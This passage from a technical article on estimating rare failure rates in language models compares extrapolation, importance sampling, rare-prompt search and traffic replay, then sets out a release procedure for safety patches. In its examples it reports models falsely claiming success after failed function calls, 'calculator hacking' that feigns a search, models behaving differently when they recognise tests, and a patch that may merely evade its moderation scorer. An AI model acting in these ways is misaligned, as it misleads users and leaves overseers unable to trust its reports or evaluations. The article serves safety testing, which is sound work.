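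The method of Reichherzer and colleagues, ALE, needs labels at only one setting. It first draws unlabelled responses over a range of settings and uses their KL divergence from the less safe model to judge where the line is still straight. It then labels 1,024 responses at one setting near the top of that range. The share of failures gives the rate, and the failures also give the slope:

d log P(failure)/ds = average of d log p_s(y)/ds over the failing responses y.

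This works because the failure rate is the sum of the failing responses' probabilities, and we can use both models' token probabilities to compute how each response's probability changes with s.

A small error in the slope has a larger effect on the estimate as the distance from the labelled data grows. In the constant-time example, the labelled batch was at s = 5.5 and contained 124 failures. A slope error of 0.2 per unit of s would change the estimate at s = 0 by a factor of e^1.1, or about 3. If the true relationship is curved, fitting a straight line adds an error that grows with the square of the distance.

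### The October 2026 comparison

Reichherzer and colleagues compared extrapolation with importance sampling on fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, using 41 failure rates that they had also measured directly. In the table, an error of 2 means that the estimate was twice or half the direct measurement, and the spread is the factor by which the ratios of estimate to measurement typically vary:

| Task | Method | Median error | Spread | Labelled responses |
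|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short expressions (29 rates) | Extrapolation | 1.36 | 1.78 | 14,300 |
| | Importance sampling, same responses | 1.35 | 1.55 | 14,300 |
| | Importance sampling, variant chosen with labels | 1.19 | 1.32 | 56,100 |
| Function bodies (12 rates) | Extrapolation | 1.39 | 2.36 | 7,200 |
| | Importance sampling, same responses | 1.30 | 6.25 | 7,200 |
| | Importance sampling, variant chosen with labels | 1.42 | 4.10 | 20,700 |

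Extrapolation estimated 37 of the 41 rates to within a factor of three. On the same targets and with the same number of labels, its median error was 1.35, compared with 2.11 for fitting a line to four settings.

On short expressions, where failures take a single form, importance sampling with a well-chosen variant was the most accurate method. Function bodies can fail in several ways, and importance sampling did badly when the amplified model rarely produced the kind of failure that the tested model did. On the same responses, its worst estimates were about 77 times too low and 11 times too high, while extrapolation's worst were about 8 times too low and 5 times too high. When the amplified model covered nearly all the failures, importance sampling was usually more accurate than extrapolation.

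Some of extrapolation's success when real failures are missing from the amplified set looks like luck. In one task, the tested model failed five times in 50,000 direct trials, each time because it used a safe file loader but didn't catch one of the loader's errors. None of those five programs appeared among the amplified failures. The extrapolated rate was still within 14% of the measured rate, but for a slightly later version of the same model it was 8 times too low.

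Both methods can miss a failure that amplification does not make more common. Suppose that after a failed function call, a patched assistant falsely reports success with probability 10⁻⁶ and silently omits the error with probability 10⁻⁵. In the less safe variant, false reports rise to 20%, but omissions stay at 10⁻⁵. A batch of 1,000 responses from this variant then contains about 200 false reports and, 99% of the time, no omissions. Importance sampling estimates the total failure rate at about 10⁻⁶, one-eleventh of the true rate, yet the effective sample size of the observed failures looks excellent. Extrapolation has the same problem because it follows the trend in false reports. In the remaining 1% of batches, an omission appears with a weight near 1, which raises the importance-sampling estimate to about 90 times the true rate.

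A tester can reduce this risk by building variants in different ways, such as steering, fine-tuning and prompting, and comparing the kinds of failure they produce. The comparison by Reichherzer and colleagues is also limited evidence about steering. They chose all their variants from the path between two versions of the model and did not reproduce the full method of Angell and colleagues, which may cover failures that this path leaves out.

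### Rare failures over many inputs

Those methods look for rare responses to given prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, which looks for rare prompts instead and needs only the model's responses. RareTrap turns random numbers into short token sequences, keeps those that cause the most severe behaviour, and makes small changes to them to search for worse ones. It estimates the probability of reaching a target severity by multiplying the shares that pass each stage. If a tenth pass each of two stages and a fifth of the last group reach the target severity, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%.

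RareTrap found extremely long responses in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and estimates the probability of such responses with as few as 200 evaluations. But these probabilities apply to its own artificial distribution of prompts. Eshra and colleagues present them as a common reference for comparing models, not as rates to expect in deployment.

### Replaying past traffic

To estimate how often a model will fail in deployment, a tester needs realistic prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take them from recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, have the new model write the next response, and count failures with automated graders. After release, they run the same graders on real traffic and compare the failure rates.

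Predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 were fixed before the outcomes were examined. The simplest baseline predicts that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. Replay was closer than this baseline to the real rate for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Among the 11 kinds whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay was closer for 8. That is encouraging, but nobody knows before release which rates will change.

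Replay was better at predicting direction. Over several releases, it correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 84% of cases where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. In cases covered by both replay and a set of difficult prompts that had caused failures before, replay was right 92% of the time and the prompt set 54%.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved. With a perfectly simulated environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about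 2.5. Weighting old prompts to match new traffic would therefore have corrected only the smaller part of the problem.

Replay has a further advantage for models that behave differently when tested. When Williams and colleagues had a model classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test conversations as tests, but 5.4% of real ones. It labelled replayed conversations as tests at close to the rate for real ones.

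The tester can replay each conversation with and without the patch. Suppose that in 100,000 conversations, 40 fail only without the patch and 10 fail only with it. The patch then prevents a net 30 failures, with a standard error of about √50, or 7. The 10 new failures are worth examining separately, because the net figure doesn't show them.

Replay can't settle claims about very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it, which is importance sampling over inputs. Even then, old conversations can't include uses that a new tool will make possible.

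### Test-Time Safety Alignment

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, report a patch that removed every flagged response from four of five models. It doesn't use importance weights, but like best-of-N it depends on a scorer. The scorer is OpenAI's moderation service, which rates text from 0 to 1 in 13 categories of harm, and the patch uses the highest rating:

1. Generate a response to the prompt and score it. Stop if the score is below 0.1.
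2. Add small random changes to the prompt's embeddings, the numerical vectors that the model reads in place of words. Generate and score a response for each of eight changed versions.
3. Estimate which direction lowers the score, move the embeddings that way, and return to step 1, for at most ten rounds.

On 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts, the number with flagged responses changed as follows:

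| Model | Without the patch | With the patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 165 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 218 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5-4B | 126 | 0 |
| Gemma 3-1B | 278 | 59 |

The same moderation service guides the search, determines when it stops, and supplies these results, so a response that meets the stopping rule will almost automatically pass the test. The highest remaining scores for the first four models are between 0.098 and 0.100. A much simpler patch that replaced every response scoring above 0.1 with a fixed refusal would also leave close to zero flagged prompts. Three other defences left 85 to 199 flagged prompts on Llama, but the comparison favours the new patch because none of them optimises the moderation score.

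Some of the improvement may be real. One step was usually enough for Llama, and its scores often fell far below the threshold, as they would if the model had switched to a refusal. But as with best-of-N, repeated attempts create more chances for a scoring error, and a search that moves towards low scores could find such errors faster.

Several further tests would settle the matter:

- **Independent judgement.** People, or a judge model with different training, should compare the responses before and after the patch without knowing which is which. If 5 of Llama's 218 flagged cases are still harmful, the patch works well on these prompts. If 150 are, it mostly evades the scorer.
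- **Longer and more varied responses.** The experiment scored 128 tokens per response, at a temperature of 0.1, which makes responses nearly deterministic. Harm could come later in a longer answer or appear at ordinary temperatures. Each prompt also had only three trials, and three successes are compatible with a failure probability of up to 63% on that prompt.
- **Usefulness.** On 210 harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, moderation scores did not rise. That doesn't show that the answers remained useful, since an empty or confused answer also scores low. The right comparison is with the fixed-refusal filter, because the patch is worth its extra seconds per prompt only if it gives better answers.
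- **Harms the scorer doesn't cover.** A false report of success after a failed function call belongs to none of the 13 categories. It would probably score below 0.1 at once, and the patch would return it unchanged.
- **Attacks on the patch.** Saglam and Kalogerias tried to reverse the search to produce harmful responses and failed. A stronger test would let attackers change the prompt's wording and look for harmful responses that score below 0.1.

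### A release procedure

The procedure below uses the example of a patch for false reports after failed function calls. The numbers are illustrative, and operators should choose their own before seeing any test results.

1. **Name the inputs and the limit.** The patch is for exchanges in which a function call has returned an error, and at most 1% of responses may misreport the result. Write down which tools, languages and formats this includes, and fix the judge and its instructions. To support a 1% limit with 95% confidence, the test needs 300 independent exchanges with no failures, or 1,000 with at most four.

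2. **Test against simple alternatives.** Replay the same exchanges with no patch, with the patch, and with a fixed message that reports the error. Use a judge that had no part in building or steering the patch, and have a person check a sample of its labels. If the fixed message does as well and users lose nothing, there is no reason to release the more complicated patch.

3. **Test unseen kinds of input.** Leave some tools and error types out of the data used to build the patch and test on those, as the MOOD benchmark does with kinds of failure. Report each kind separately. With 20 kinds, the chance that at least one 95% bound is wrong can reach 64% if the tests are independent. Requiring 99.75% confidence for each keeps this chance below 5%, but doubles the trials needed for a bound without failures from 3/f to 6/f.

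4. **Test reworded inputs.** Write at least 25 versions of each request, find the worst for each, and measure it again with new responses, so that a lucky or unlucky first sample doesn't decide the result. Then have people try to break the finished patch, since the worst-case bound for a limited shift does not apply to inputs that an attacker writes.

5. **Set an abstention fallback.** Send an exchange to the fixed message or a person if it is unlike the calibration data, if its estimated density ratio is above a limit such as 20, or if the scorer is unavailable. Test the fallback too, and set a limit on how often the system may use it for each language and tool.

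6. **Log inputs with high weights.** Record the estimated ratio, the patch's version and its decision. Label all the high-weight exchanges and a random sample of the rest, because an input of a missing kind can get a low ratio by mistake. Suppose 100,000 exchanges include 1,000 with high weights, of which 30 fail, and reviewers find two failures in a random 1% of the others. Each of those two stands for 100 exchanges, so the estimated failure rate is (30 + 200)/100,000, or 0.23%.

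7. **Define what triggers withdrawal.** If reviewers label 500 random failed calls a week, a true rate of 1% gives five failures on average and 12 or more in about one week in 200. Twelve failures in a week is then a reasonable trigger. At a true rate of 5%, it would almost certainly be met in the first week. Other triggers could be a single failure that causes serious harm, a sharp rise in abstention, or a doubling in the share of high-weight inputs. A change to the language model, system prompt, sampling settings or scorer should also suspend the approval until the tests have been repeated.

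When withdrawing a patch, the operator should move the affected exchanges to the fallback, because just switching the patch off would bring back the original failures. The operator should also compare the rates predicted before release with those observed afterwards, using the same judge, as Williams and colleagues do. If the predictions were wrong by a factor of 20, the next patch needs a much wider safety margin.
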